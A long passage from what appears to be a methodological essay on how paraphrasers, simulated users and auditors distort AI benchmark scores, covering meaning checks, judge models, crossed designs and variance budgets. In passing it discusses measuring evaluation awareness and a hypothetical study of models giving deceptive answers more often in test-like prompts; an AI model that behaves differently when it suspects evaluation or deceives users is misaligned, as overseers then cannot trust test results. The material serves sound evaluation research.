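Branching keeps the shared history and changes a single message. In the manic-episode test, an evaluator could write one version of the message that mentions the savings account and one that doesn't, then run each 20 times from the same point. The difference in how often the target helps would measure the effect of mentioning the account. The auditor's rollbacks can't measure this, because the auditor usually changes several things at once and tends to stop when it gets the behaviour it is looking for.

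The shared history can also come from real use, as in two methods that Ahlqvist and colleagues describe. LURE replays real agent sessions and adds the test prompt at the end. In OpenAI's deployment simulations, the company removes identifying details from real conversations and has a new model continue them. The model shows signs of evaluation awareness about as often as models do in ordinary use. But real conversations will contain few of the emergencies that auditors invent, so this second method is better suited to common failures than to rare and dangerous ones.

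## Checking whether a reworded question kept its meaning

Evaluators can check whether a reworded question has kept its meaning by comparing embeddings, testing for entailment, asking a judge model or people, or solving the new question from scratch. Each check misses some kinds of changes in meaning, and even a small change can make the results misleading.

### The cost of a few damaged questions

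Suppose a relay damages 5% of a test's questions. The target model answers 90% of the intact questions correctly but only 20% of the damaged ones, where the old answer sometimes happens to be right. Its score is

0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 20 = 86.5.

The model did as well as before on the questions that kept their meaning, but its overall score fell 3.5 points from the 90% it scored on the original wording. An evaluator who sees only the overall scores would naturally conclude that the model is fragile.

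In general, if a relay damages a share d of the questions, and the model's accuracy is a on intact questions and b on damaged ones, its score drops by d(a − b), so strong models can lose the most. A model that scores 50% on intact questions would lose only 1.5 points to the same damage. Bad paraphrases can therefore make better models look more dependent on exact wording than weaker ones.

In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) examined two programs that replaced words with synonyms until a language model made a mistake. The swaps were supposed to keep the text's meaning but often didn't. When the researchers tightened the programs' similarity limits to match human judgements, the programs' success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points. Tighter limits also rule out some swaps that keep the meaning, so some of the lost successes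 were valid.

### Embedding similarity

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text. Embedding models try to give texts with similar meanings similar lists, and the usual measure of closeness between two lists u and v is the cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖).

The cosine similarity between the lists of numbers that represent two questions is 1 if the lists point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. An evaluator sets a threshold and keeps the paraphrases that score above it.

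The simplest embedding counts the words in a text, so anyone can work out the scores for a question like the one about girl scouts that lost its "not" in German. The original question here is "How many girls are not in the scouts?"

| New wording | Same question? | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|
| "How many girls are in the scouts?" | No | 7/√(8 × 7) = 0.94 |
| "What is the number of girls outside the scouts?" | Yes | 4/√(8 × 11) = 0.43 |

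Modern embedding models represent "how many" and "the number of" as close in meaning, so they would rate the second wording much higher. But they still tend to rate a sentence as very similar to the original when it differs by one short word, even if that word changes the meaning, as "not", "each" or "before" can.

Embedding models are also sensitive to wording. *PTEB* (Frank and Afli, 2025) used Gemma 3 27B to paraphrase sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, then compared five embedding models' similarity scores with the human ratings. The models' correlation with the ratings fell by 3.9 points out of 100 on average, and by 10.5 points on one dataset, though it should not have fallen if the models responded only to meaning. Some of the drop may have occurred because the paraphrases changed the meaning slightly, since judge models gave them average similarity ratings between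 4.2 and 4.7 out of 5.

### Entailment in both directions

One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Classifiers trained on pairs of sentences estimate the probability of entailment, and an evaluator can require a high probability both from the original question to the reworded one and from the reworded one to the original.

Entailment has to be tested in both directions to catch additions as well as losses. If a relay changes "She took 3 at 8 am" to "She took 3 at 8 am and another at noon", the new text entails the old one, but the old one doesn't entail the new. If the relay shortens the sentence to "She took 3", only the old text entails the other. Testing both directions should also catch a dropped "not", which embeddings handle badly.

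Even a perfect entailment classifier would miss some harmful changes. In the tablet question, a relay added that the woman was "one short of the limit". That remark follows from the limit and the dose, so the two versions entail each other and the check passes the paraphrase, even though it gives away the answer.

Entailment is also a relation between statements. A question such as "How many more may she take?" is neither true nor false, so strictly speaking it doesn't entail anything. The classifier still returns a number, but it is less clear what the number means.

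### A judge model's rating

A judge model can follow instructions about what counts as a change, which makes it more flexible than a formula. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) used one to audit a test of agents that call software tools. GPT-5 mini had paraphrased the users' requests, and GPT-5.4 rated 50 of the paraphrases against the originals on a scale from 1 to 5. A 5 means identical intent and information, a 3 means some detail has become ambiguous, and a 1 or 2 means the intent has shifted or broken. All 50 paraphrases got a 5.

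This is a good result, but 50 is a small sample. If 5.8% of all the paraphrased requests were broken, a random sample of 50 would still contain none about one time in twenty:

(1 − 0.058)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

So even if the judge never makes a mistake, the true rate could still be nearly 6%. In the earlier example, that rate would lower a score of 90% by about 4 points, so the audit can't rule out that damage caused all of a 3.5-point drop. An evaluator would need about 300 pairs with no failures to lower the limit to 1%.

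The result also depends on what counts as broken. The same judge checked 46 paraphrased descriptions of the tools' parameters and again scored none below 3, but three got exactly 3. In one of them, "standard deviation" had become "variance measure". The variance is the square of the standard deviation, so an agent that took the new description literally might enter 9 where the tool expected 3. Counting ambiguous cases as broken raises the rate for these descriptions from zero to 6.5%.

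Some of the requests were barely reworded, so they were easy to approve. One paraphrase of a conversation about opening a bank account changed "account number" to "account ID" and apparently little else.

If a judge gives 50 paraphrases perfect ratings, the paraphrases may all be perfect, or the judge may be too lenient. To find out, an evaluator can include paraphrases with known errors and count how many the judge catches. Frank and Afli took a related precaution and compared their judge models with human similarity ratings before using them. Gemma 3 27B had the highest average correlation, at 0.83. The 12-billion-parameter version was almost as good, but the one-billion-parameter version reached only 0.33.

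The judges also did worse on longer texts. Their average correlation was above 0.80 for sentences of fewer than ten words but 0.64 for texts of 20 words or more, and on one dataset it fell to 0.32. Many test questions are longer than 20 words. Gemma was also most accurate on pairs that people considered very similar, while a checker mainly needs to recognise the pairs that aren't. Two questions can be very similar and have different answers, so a high similarity rating doesn't guarantee that a reworded question has the same answer as the original.

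### Human comparison

People can judge whether two questions ask the same thing without a formula or a threshold, but they do it slowly, so human audits are usually small. In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 rewrite 400 responses with as little overlap in wording as possible. They paraphrased responses rather than questions because they were studying reward models, which score the quality of answers. They read 40 of the rewrites and found 39 valid. GPT-5 mini then compared all 400 with the originals and flagged 9 (2.25%).

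The two figures agree well, although one failure in 40 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 11%. But they don't measure quite the same thing. The invalid paraphrase answered a prompt for which only one exact wording was correct, such as the name of a particular country. GPT-5 mini received the two responses but not the prompt, so it couldn't tell when the exact words mattered. Its instructions also asked only whether the meanings were similar.

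Human readers miss things too, especially when their instructions tell them to look for something else. Human auditors in *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* approved rewrites that had turned a role-play into a request for advice. The instructions need to mention whatever the test depends on. For translated questions, the readers also have to know both languages, and back-translation is only a partial substitute.

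### Solving the new question

In the remaining check, a person or a model answers the reworded question without seeing the original or the answer key, and the evaluator compares the answer with the key. This can catch small changes that a quick comparison of the two wordings would miss, such as the one in the German question about discounted glasses.

The solver should be allowed to reply that a question has no single answer. Otherwise, if a rewording dropped the 24-hour period from the tablet question, the solver might still guess the right answer, and the question would appear to have kept its meaning.

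Solving a reworded question and comparing the result with the answer key can't detect a change that leaves the answer the same, such as an added hint. This check also doesn't work for opinion questions, which have no answer key.

This check can also fail if the solver remembers the original task, as models often did with Ismailov and Asanova's altered programming problems. It would then give the original answer, and a paraphrase that changed the question's meaning would pass. A person who has never seen the benchmark would be a safer solver, as would a program that computes the answer from the numbers in the new text.

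Solvers also make ordinary mistakes. A solver that gets 90% of intact questions right will disagree with the answer key on 10% of good paraphrases. If the evaluator throws all of these out, only questions that the solver gets right will remain. It is better to have someone read the disputed questions. Those on which several strong models give the same new answer should come first, because independent mistakes rarely produce the same wrong number.

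### A pipeline that combines the checks

*Same Question, Different Answers*, from the University of Maryland, combines several of these checks and then measures how unstable models' answers are on the paraphrases that pass. Each question goes through four steps:

1. GPT-4.1 mini writes paraphrases, each with a tip such as reordering the clauses or using a more formal tone.
2. A program counts the words that a paraphrase shares with the original and divides by the length of the shorter text. It keeps the paraphrase only if the result is below 0.8.
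3. GPT-4.1 mini reads both versions and says yes or no to whether they have the same meaning, constraints and assumptions.
4. An entailment classifier compares them in both directions, and each direction must score at least 0.75.

The second step removes near-copies, so it checks whether the wording differs, not whether the meaning is the same. It would reject "How many girls are in the scouts?" because all seven words also appear in the original. But "What number of girls are in the scouts?" also omits the "not", and it would pass because it shares only five of its eight words with the original. The last two steps have to catch that omission.

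In their tips, the researchers allow a switch between question and statement and ask for tones such as "confident" or "supportive". These tips are fine for factual questions and arithmetic, but they would interfere with a test of sycophancy.

Five annotators checked about 1,250 pairs and agreed with the pipeline on 98.0% of those from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 96.9% of those from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts. Agreement was lower in mathematics, at 94.6% for MATH-500 and 92.4% for GSM8K, a set of school problems. The researchers' account implies that all of these pairs had passed the filters. If so, the annotators considered 7.6% of the accepted GSM8K paraphrases to be different questions.

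That is enough to account for the whole average drop on GSM8K. GPT-4.1 got 94.0% of the original questions right and 89.7% of the paraphrases. If it did as well on intact paraphrases as on the originals, it would score 89.7% overall by getting 37% of the damaged ones right, which is plausible. Ten strong models or settings all scored between 94.0% and 95.9% on the originals and between 88.9% and 91.1% on the paraphrases, so they may all have failed the same damaged questions. The researchers could test this by reading the paraphrases that every strong model failed.

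The damage has a larger effect on a measure that requires a model to answer every version of a question correctly, because one bad paraphrase is enough to make a reliable model fail. GPT-4.1 passed this test on 70.0% of the GSM8K questions, 24 points below its ordinary score. The researchers describe gaps of this kind as a lack of reliability. But each question had about 8.4 paraphrases, and if 7.6% of paraphrases were damaged at random, about half of the questions would have at least one bad version. The damage probably clusters on questions that are hard to reword, which would make the share smaller.

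The researchers' mismatch rate is the share of questions for which the result on the original wording differs from the most common result on the paraphrases. Using a majority vote makes the rate much less sensitive to an occasional paraphrase that changes the question's meaning. The researchers also recalculated the rate after adding a requirement that GPT-5 approve every paraphrase. This requirement raised human agreement on GSM8K to about 97.7%.

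| Target model | Mismatch, GPT-4.1 mini as judge | Mismatch, GPT-5 must also agree |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.09% | 1.98% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 2.66% | 1.35% |
| GPT-4o | 2.88% | 2.08% |
| Llama 3 8B | 13.68% | 13.10% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 17.70% | 18.78% |

The researchers conclude that stricter judging leaves their findings unchanged, but this holds only for the weaker models, whose answers do seem to depend on the wording. For the three GPT-4 models, the stricter check removed between a quarter and a half of the mismatch, which was already small. These models were therefore fairly stable on simple arithmetic when the reworded questions kept their meaning.

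More instability remained on the factual tests, where people found few bad paraphrases. GPT-4.1 failed most paraphrases of 5.8% of the TruthfulQA questions it had originally answered correctly, and got most paraphrases right for 13.5% of those it had originally answered incorrectly. On SimpleQA, the figures were 11.3% and 7.2%. Random sampling can't explain these changes because the researchers used deterministic decoding, and an occasional bad paraphrase would rarely change the majority result.

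The largest mismatch rates need careful interpretation, though, because an answer on the factual tests can be correct, incorrect or not attempted. Qwen3 1.7B had a mismatch rate of 21.8% on SimpleQA but answered only 1.1% of the original questions correctly, so nearly all of its changes must have been between giving a wrong answer and declining to answer. The inconsistency is real, but the model wasn't losing knowledge it had shown before.

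### Similar questions, different answers

A model can answer a question and its paraphrase differently even when the pair passes every check for equivalence. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find such pairs. They rewarded it for paraphrases that DeepSeek-V3 accepted as equivalent and that differed from the small model's other attempts. In a second stage, it had to write paraphrases that Qwen2.5-3B answered incorrectly, although Qwen had answered the original questions correctly. Paraphrases that DeepSeek-V3 rejected received no reward.

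The researchers then tried the paraphrases on other models, again using only questions that each model had first answered correctly. A wrong answer counted as a failure only if DeepSeek-V3 accepted the paraphrase. The table gives the results on TruthfulQA.

| Target model | Failed a single paraphrase | Failed at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0% | 87.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 87.0% |
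| DeepSeek-V3 | 41.7% | 54.2% |
| GPT-5 | 6.2% | 14.6% |

Bad paraphrases can explain only a little of this for the weaker models. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 87.5% of the paraphrases, while human annotators accepted 83% in a sample of 100 questions. If the annotators were right and DeepSeek-V3 accepted everything they did, about 4.5% of all paraphrases were damaged but still accepted. The difference could be chance in a sample this small, and the share could be higher if DeepSeek-V3 also rejected some paraphrases that the annotators accepted. At 4.5%, damaged paraphrases could explain only about a tenth of Qwen's failures, but most of GPT-5's.

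The failure rates still exaggerate how much rewording reduces a model's accuracy. The researchers reworded only questions the model had first answered correctly, so its accuracy on them could only fall, and some of those correct answers were probably lucky. Qwen2.5-3B had answered only 31% of the original questions correctly. The paraphraser's instructions also suggested double negatives, nested clauses and archaic phrasing, which few users would choose. In the Maryland study, which used gentler instructions, Qwen2.5-7B failed most of the paraphrases of 16.4% of the TruthfulQA questions it had first answered correctly. Given a single paraphrase from Yu and colleagues' generator, it failed 45.5% of the time. The two studies scored answers differently, but the style of the paraphrases probably explains a good part of the gap.

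How the failure rate is calculated also affects the comparison between paraphrasers. The denominator includes questions whose paraphrase the judge rejected, so having more paraphrases accepted is enough to raise a paraphraser's failure rate. Before training, the judge accepted 64.7% of the generator's paraphrases, and the failure rate with Qwen2.5-3B was 32.9%. After training, the figures were 87.5% and 48.0%. Dividing the failure rate by the acceptance rate gives a failure rate among accepted paraphrases of roughly 51% before training and 55% after. Most of the apparent gain therefore came from writing more paraphrases that passed the judge, and only a little from making them harder.

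Yu and colleagues also looked for signs of the change inside the model. They took an internal representation of each question from the middle layers of Qwen2.5-3B and measured the distance between the original and the paraphrase, d_Q. They then did the same for each question followed by the model's answer, d_QA, and computed

Δ = d_QA − d_Q.

Δ was mostly positive for paraphrases that caused failures and mostly negative or near zero for the others. The researchers conclude that a small difference between questions can grow into a larger difference between responses. But a failed pair contains two different answers by definition, which should make the combined texts differ more. Δ therefore reflects the failure but doesn't explain it. It also doesn't show whether the paraphrase was faithful, because a question with a changed meaning would also produce a changed answer.

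In one example, the correct answer was "Greek", but one paraphrase drew the answer "English" and another drew "film". "English" is wrong but is the same kind of answer as "Greek", so the model seems to have interpreted the question correctly. "Film" suggests that the model misread the question, perhaps because the wording was confusing. Evaluators may want to count these errors separately, since a clearer paraphrase could prevent the second without improving the model's knowledge.

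### Judges that share the paraphraser's blind spots

If a model thinks that "variance measure" means the same as "standard deviation", it may substitute one for the other in a paraphrase and then approve the paraphrase as a judge. A second check by the same model is less useful than it seems because it can repeat the same mistake. Suppose 5% of paraphrases are damaged and a judge misses a fifth of those, so that 1% of all paraphrases are damaged but approved. A second judge that independently misses a fifth would reduce this to 0.2%, but one that misses exactly the same cases would not reduce it at all.

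In the Maryland study, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the paraphrases, judged whether they kept their meaning, helped to grade the factual answers and was also one of the 13 models tested. Adding GPT-5 as a second judge reduced the disagreement with people on GSM8K from 7.6% to about 2.3%, so GPT-5 caught errors that the first judge had missed. Both models come from the same developer, and it isn't clear what a judge from another developer would have found in the remaining 2.3%. The judge and the paraphraser in *AgentRobustBench* also share a developer.

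Frank and Afli used Gemma 3 27B as both paraphraser and judge, then used three models from other developers to check its scores. Gemma gave its own paraphrases an average of 4.26 out of 5, and the other models gave them averages between 4.22 and 4.68, so Gemma evidently didn't favour its own work. However, all four models may have missed the same errors, which could only be detected by comparing their scores with people's or by testing them on paraphrases with planted errors.

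Training a paraphraser against a judge makes the problem worse. In *Hallucination-R1*, if DeepSeek-V3 accepts a paraphrase that changes the question's meaning, that paraphrase is likely to earn a high reward, because the answering model will respond to the new question and miss the old answer. Training therefore rewards the paraphraser for exploiting the judge's errors. Two other judges accepted 83.7% and 85.8% of its paraphrases, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3's 87.5%. This is reassuring, because if the paraphraser had learned mainly to exploit DeepSeek-V3's errors, the other judges should have accepted far fewer of its paraphrases.

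When DeepSeek-V3 paraphrased the questions without special training, Qwen2.5-7B failed 50.8% of the time, compared with 45.5% when the trained generator reworded them. This suggests that the failures don't depend on exploiting the judge, though DeepSeek-V3 was judging its own paraphrases and accepted 97.7% of them.

### Questions that drop out

Strict checks make the remaining paraphrases more trustworthy, but they also change which questions are in the test. A question full of names, numbers and technical terms is hard to reword without either keeping most of its words or altering its meaning. The Maryland pipeline's overlap limit removes paraphrases that keep too many of the original words, and its later steps remove those that change the meaning, so such a question may end up with few paraphrases or none. The response that had to name one particular country is an extreme case because it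 has no valid paraphrase.

Discarding questions that are hard to reword can distort a comparison even if every remaining paraphrase is perfect. Suppose a model scores 90% on 80 questions that are easy to reword and 50% on 20 that are hard, for a published overall score of 82%. The evaluator discards the hard ones, and the model scores 88% on paraphrases of the rest. Rewording seems to have raised the score by 6 points from the published 82%, but it actually lowered the score on those 80 questions by 2 points.

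Using the same questions on both sides solves that problem, but the result still applies only to questions that are easy to reword. A model may be less stable on the dense technical questions that dropped out, or it may be more stable because their exact terms leave less room for misunderstanding. Evaluators can at least report how many questions they lost and how the model did on the original versions.

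Models can also end up being scored on different sets of questions. Of 511 TruthfulQA questions, the Maryland researchers' results cover 419 for GPT-3.5 but only 226 for Qwen3 1.7B in its reasoning mode, probably because the researchers kept an answer's grade only when at least three of four judge models agreed on it. If answers that are hard to grade are also more likely to change with the wording, a model that loses many of them will look more stable than it is.

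The instability that the Maryland researchers measured may not be a "conservative lower bound", as they call it. Their reason is that real users vary their wording more than a filtered set of paraphrases does, which would justify the term if the filters left only sound paraphrases. But damaged paraphrases that slip through raise the measured instability, while discarding difficult questions may lower it. On GSM8K, where people rejected 7.6% of the pairs under the original filters, the damaged paraphrases could easily have the larger effect.

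## Designing an evaluation that separates the intermediary from the model

A rewording can change a score even when it passes every check that it preserves the question's meaning. To separate the relay's effect from the model's, an evaluator has to plan comparisons in advance, because scores obtained through one relay do not show how the model would have scored through another.

### Four conditions

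Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether models lie less when a role-play prompt looks more like real use. A language model, relay A, rewrites the prompts to make them realistic. Comparing these with the originals isn't enough, because rewriting changes more than realism. The evaluator therefore adds a neutral rewrite, in which relay A rewords each prompt just as heavily but leaves it looking like a test. A model from another developer, relay B, also writes realistic versions from the same instructions. The results here are hypothetical:

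| Condition | Deceptive answers |
|---|---|
| Original prompt, word for word | 60% |
| Neutral rewrite by relay A | 54% |
| Realistic rewrite by relay A | 38% |
| Realistic rewrite by relay B | 49% |

Relay A's realistic rewrites lower deception by 22 points. Its neutral rewrites lower it by 6, so 6 points come from rewording alone and the other 16 from the instruction to add realism. Relay B's realistic rewrites lower deception by only 11 points, so the size of the effect depends heavily on which model does the rewriting. Relay B may have added less realism, or its ordinary rewording may raise deception. The evaluator would need neutral rewrites from relay B to distinguish these explanations.

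The 16 points measure the effect of realism only if the neutral rewrite makes every other change that the realistic rewrite makes. In *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate*, the realistic versions also turned role-play into requests for advice, so a neutral rewrite would have needed to ask for advice while still looking like a test. The 6 points may also include the effect of prompts whose meaning changed in rewriting, which only an equivalence check would detect.

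Two further controls test the evaluator's own methods. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, a study of judge models, Anand (2026) collected extra sets of answers from twelve systems without changing any settings. The true difference between two such sets is zero, so any significant difference is a false positive. An evaluator can do the same by running the verbatim control twice. To test a judge of meaning, Tran included edits that change the content on purpose. The judge rated 15% of these as keeping the meaning, compared with 67% of the edits meant to preserve it. If the two rates had been close, the judge's approval would have been weak evidence that an edit kept the meaning.

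### When no original exists

A simulated user works from a brief and an auditor from a seed instruction, so the target model can't receive "the original". The evaluator can still compare relays with each other, but this leaves a gap. Write the score obtained through relay r as

S_r = S + b + d_r,

where S is the score the model would get if someone conveyed the task exactly as intended, b is an error common to all the relays, and d_r is relay r's own deviation. Subtracting one relay's score from another's removes both S and b. If every simulated customer makes the task ten points too easy, they will agree with each other and all be wrong, and averaging over a hundred of them won't help.

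Estimating b requires a reference from outside the set of relays. For this reference, Laban and colleagues used the complete instructions in a single message, and other researchers used human participants. Neither is a true verbatim control, because the single message removes the conversation and the participants make errors of their own. Zhou and colleagues conclude that success with a simulator shows only that an agent can handle that simulator, and that claims about real users need separate evidence from people.

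### Every item through every relay

If relay A rewords the first half of a test and relay B the second half, a difference in scores could come from the relays or from the questions. A crossed design avoids this by sending every item through every relay. Jain and Sandhu (2026), in *UserProxyBench*, did so with seven simulated users and 375 customer service tasks, and kept GPT-5.5 as the agent throughout. The agent's average success, with four areas of business counting equally, ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% depending on the simulated user. The two users at the extremes differed much more in some areas than in others:

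| Simulated user | Telecom | Airline | Retail | Banking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.5% | 88.0% | 88.6% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 89.5% | 64.0% | 58.8% | 45.4% |
| Difference | 7.0 | 24.0 | 29.8 | 0.0 |

A relay can therefore affect a score in two ways. It may make all tasks easier or harder (a main effect) or only certain tasks (an interaction between relay and item). An evaluator who had tried both users only on banking tasks would have concluded that the choice of user didn't matter.

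With n items, m relays and k runs of each item with each relay, the variance of the average score is

Var = σ²_item/n + σ²_relay/m + σ²_interaction/(nm) + σ²_run/(nmk).

Each σ² is the variance that one source contributes to a single result. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured average and the one that unlimited items, relays and runs would give. The second term, the relay's main effect, doesn't contain n, so adding items to an evaluation with one relay shrinks every term except that one, and the standard error can't fall below σ_relay.

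Jain and Sandhu ran each combination only once. This still gives a valid average, but it can't separate the interaction from run noise. If the agent fails a task with one user and passes it with another, the cause may be a difference between the users or random variation between runs. Anand therefore ran every combination three times.

### Four simulators, worked through

Seshadri and colleagues report how GPT-4o did as the agent on tau-bench's 115 retail tasks with four different simulated customers. Each figure is an average of three runs:

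| Simulated customer | Average success | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 67.8% | 1.2 |
| Sonnet 3.7 | 67.0% | 3.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 75.9% | 3.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 71.3% | 1.9 |

The spread between simulators, once run noise is removed, takes four steps to calculate:

1. The four averages have a mean of 70.5 and a variance of 16.4.
2. The variance between runs is 1.2², 3.3², 3.5² and 1.9² for the four simulators, or 7.0 on average.
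3. Each simulator's figure averages three runs, so run noise contributes 7.0/3 = 2.3 to the variance of 16.4.
4. This leaves 14.1, whose square root is about 3.8 points.

An evaluator who picks one simulator should thus expect the choice alone to move the result by about 3.8 points. Averaging over four simulators divides this by √4, to about 1.9 points. Running a single simulator on thousands of extra tasks would leave the 3.8 points almost unchanged.

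Adding tasks would still reduce the 3.8 points somewhat, because part of it comes from interaction between simulator and task, which averages out over more tasks. If that interaction had a standard deviation of 20 points per task, it would contribute 20²/115 = 3.5 to the variance of 14.1, leaving a standard deviation of 3.3 points that extra tasks can't reduce.

Four simulators are also too few to estimate precisely how much simulators vary. Run noise alone would produce a spread this large only about 1% of the time, so the differences are probably real. But under the usual assumption of a normal distribution, a 95% confidence interval for the spread runs from about 2 to 15 points.

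### Are the simulators a random sample?

The reduction to 1.9 points depends on the assumption that the four simulators are a random sample from a larger population, which they are not. Two are versions of the same developer's model, and a third is the model that also played the agent. If related models make similar mistakes, these four provide less information than four independent simulators would.

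The assumption matters only if the evaluator wants to generalise to simulators in general, in which case the standard error is 2.0 points. For the agent's average performance with these four simulators on these 115 tasks, the relay term drops out of the formula, and run noise leaves a standard error of only 0.8 points. Since the same data give both figures, a margin of error is hard to interpret unless the evaluator says whether it applies to these four simulators or to simulators in general.

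Researchers differ on whether to treat the AI models used in an evaluation as random (sampled from a larger population) or fixed. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats the models that grade essays as representative of a larger population of graders. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, treats prompt wordings as random but judge models as fixed, because researchers usually choose a judge deliberately and don't want to generalise to all possible judges. By the same reasoning, a paraphraser's wordings would be random and the paraphraser itself fixed. That suits a benchmark that will always use the same paraphraser, but it doesn't support a claim that a model is robust to rewording in general.

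Anand's results show how much reliability depends on the population of judges. He calculated the reliability of scores on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. Reliability here is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between the systems tested. With a single judge and unlimited questions, it could reach at most 0.60 if he counted all nine of his judges as possible choices, and at most 0.80 if he left out three that he had included as test cases, one of them deliberately weak.

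### Comparing two models

When two models answer the same items through the same relays, a relay that raises both scores by five points leaves the difference between them unchanged. Comparisons are therefore safer than absolute scores, but only if the relay affects both models equally, which it may not. Gemma's rewordings of the questions about scientific data, for example, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by about 6 points more than GPT-5.4's.

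Let σ²_mr be the variance of this interaction between model and relay. It adds 2σ²_mr/m to the variance of a difference between two models, and this term again doesn't depend on the number of items. Anand derives the corresponding term for judges, which limits how reliable an evaluation with one judge can be. On one version of the MT-Bench test, reaching a reliability of 0.75 took 30 questions with two judges or 77 with one. A single judge couldn't reach 0.80 with any number of questions.

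If each model has a different relay, the evaluation can't separate the relay's effect from the model's. This can happen by accident in a conversation, even when the design pairs every relay with every model (a crossed design), because a simulated user may drift towards a different persona with each agent.

### Dividing a limited budget

Crossing everything is expensive, and the best division of a budget depends on which source of variance is largest. Take an interaction of 20 points, as above, and suppose that the standard deviation is 29 points for tasks, 3.3 for simulators and 28 for runs. These values roughly reproduce the spreads in the retail experiment. With 345 conversations to spend, the formula gives:

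| Tasks | Simulators | Runs of each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 | 1 | 3 | 4.9 points |
| 345 | 1 | 1 | 4.1 points |
| 115 | 3 | 1 | 3.8 points |
| 69 | 5 | 1 | 4.2 points |

Repeating the same conversations is the worst use of the money. Adding two simulators helps slightly more than adding 230 tasks, and it doesn't require anyone to write new tasks. Five simulators are too many here because the budget would then cover too few tasks.

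An evaluator won't know these variances in advance. Messing recommends estimating them with a small crossed pilot, then doing a calculation like the one in the table. He tried this on AILuminate, a benchmark on which judge models decide whether answers are safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and the main effect of prompt wording for less than 0.5%. Going from one prompt and one judge to three of each cut the projected standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three judges and eight repetitions cost 120 times as much as one prompt and one judge, and reduced the error by only another 5%.

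On MMLU, which needs no judge, differences between questions accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompt wording for 2.7%. It therefore made sense to add questions first and vary the prompt only once the questions ran out. Calling the model three times with each question instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error. Messing warns that such recommendations depend on which prompts and judges were in the pilot. For example, a pilot with three similar paraphrasers would make the choice of paraphraser look unimportant.

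### Many wordings from few runs

Even a good allocation may leave an evaluator with dozens of wordings and too little money to test each one fully. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced a method for this, PromptEval. Earlier researchers had already recommended averaging over many prompts, but at the full price. PromptEval estimates the results from a small fraction of the runs:

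1. A program spreads the available runs evenly, so that each prompt template meets about as many questions as any other, and each question about as many templates.
2. It fits a model in which template i has a quality θᵢ, question j has a difficulty βⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^−(θᵢ − βⱼ)).
3. For every template, it combines the observed results with predictions for the questions that the template never met.
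4. The estimated scores form a distribution, from which the evaluator can read the median or the score with an unlucky wording.

A plain average would score a template too low if it happened to be tested on hard questions. PromptEval corrects for this by using other templates' results on the same questions to estimate how hard they are. On MMLU, it accurately estimated the distribution of scores over 100 templates with only as many runs as it takes to test two templates in full. Estimating the median took few runs, but estimating the scores of the best and worst templates took more. More elaborate versions also use features of a template's text to predict its quality.

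The templates in this study wrapped an unchanged question in different instructions and formatting. Paraphrases are harder to fit into the model because the third paraphrase of one question has nothing in common with the third paraphrase of another, so they can't share a θ. A relay and its instructions can keep the same θ across questions, so an evaluator could let θᵢ stand for the i-th simulator prompt or paraphrasing model and test many of them with little computation. However, the simple version of the model has no interaction term, so it would fit badly if a relay damaged only certain questions. A relay that damages questions would also receive a low θ, as if its wording were difficult. Polo and colleagues leave open how to choose the templates, and for relays that choice includes checking that they preserve meaning.

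*Evalita-LLM* (2025), an Italian benchmark, scores each task with several prompts and reports both the best and the average result, but it doesn't estimate results for prompts it hasn't run. *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2026) finds that the top-ranked prompt frequently changes when the budget is small, which is a reason to report a distribution rather than a single winner. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, recommends statistical models that split up the variance of benchmark results. HiBayES, a framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, fits models of this kind to data with several levels, such as repeated runs within questions and questions within subjects.

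### How much variation comes from wording?

The study by Kunievsky and Evans applies a crossed design to their definition of understanding intent, by measuring how much of the variation in a model's answers comes from intent and how much from wording. For numerical answers v, scaled to have a total variance of 1, they define

- intent sensitivity, IS = Var_I(E[v | I]), the variance between the average answers for different intents I;
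- articulation sensitivity, AS = E_I[Var_p(E[v | p])], the variance between the average answers for different wordings p of the same intent;
- model uncertainty, MU = E[Var(v | p)], the variance between repeated answers to the same wording.

The three shares add up to 1. Suppose a model estimates that a 5 km trip takes 10 minutes with one wording and 14 with another, and that a 20 km trip takes 30 and 34 minutes. The averages for the two trips are 12 and 32, which have a variance of 100. The wordings contribute a variance of 4. If repeated answers to one prompt have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, they contribute 9 more. Of the total variance of 113, intent accounts for 88%, wording for 4% and uncertainty for 8%.

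Intents correspond to the items in the earlier formula, and wordings correspond to the relays. AS combines the main effect of wording with the interaction between wording and intent.

Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4.1 write questions that call for rough estimates, in areas such as transport and personal finance. They describe 24 tasks, each with 12 intents, with 10 paraphrases of each intent and 25 answers to each paraphrase. That makes 72,000 answers per model, but they report about 354,000, which would fit 24 tasks in each of their five areas. They created the paraphrases by translating each question through a series of languages and back into English, and GPT-4.1 removed those that changed the intent.

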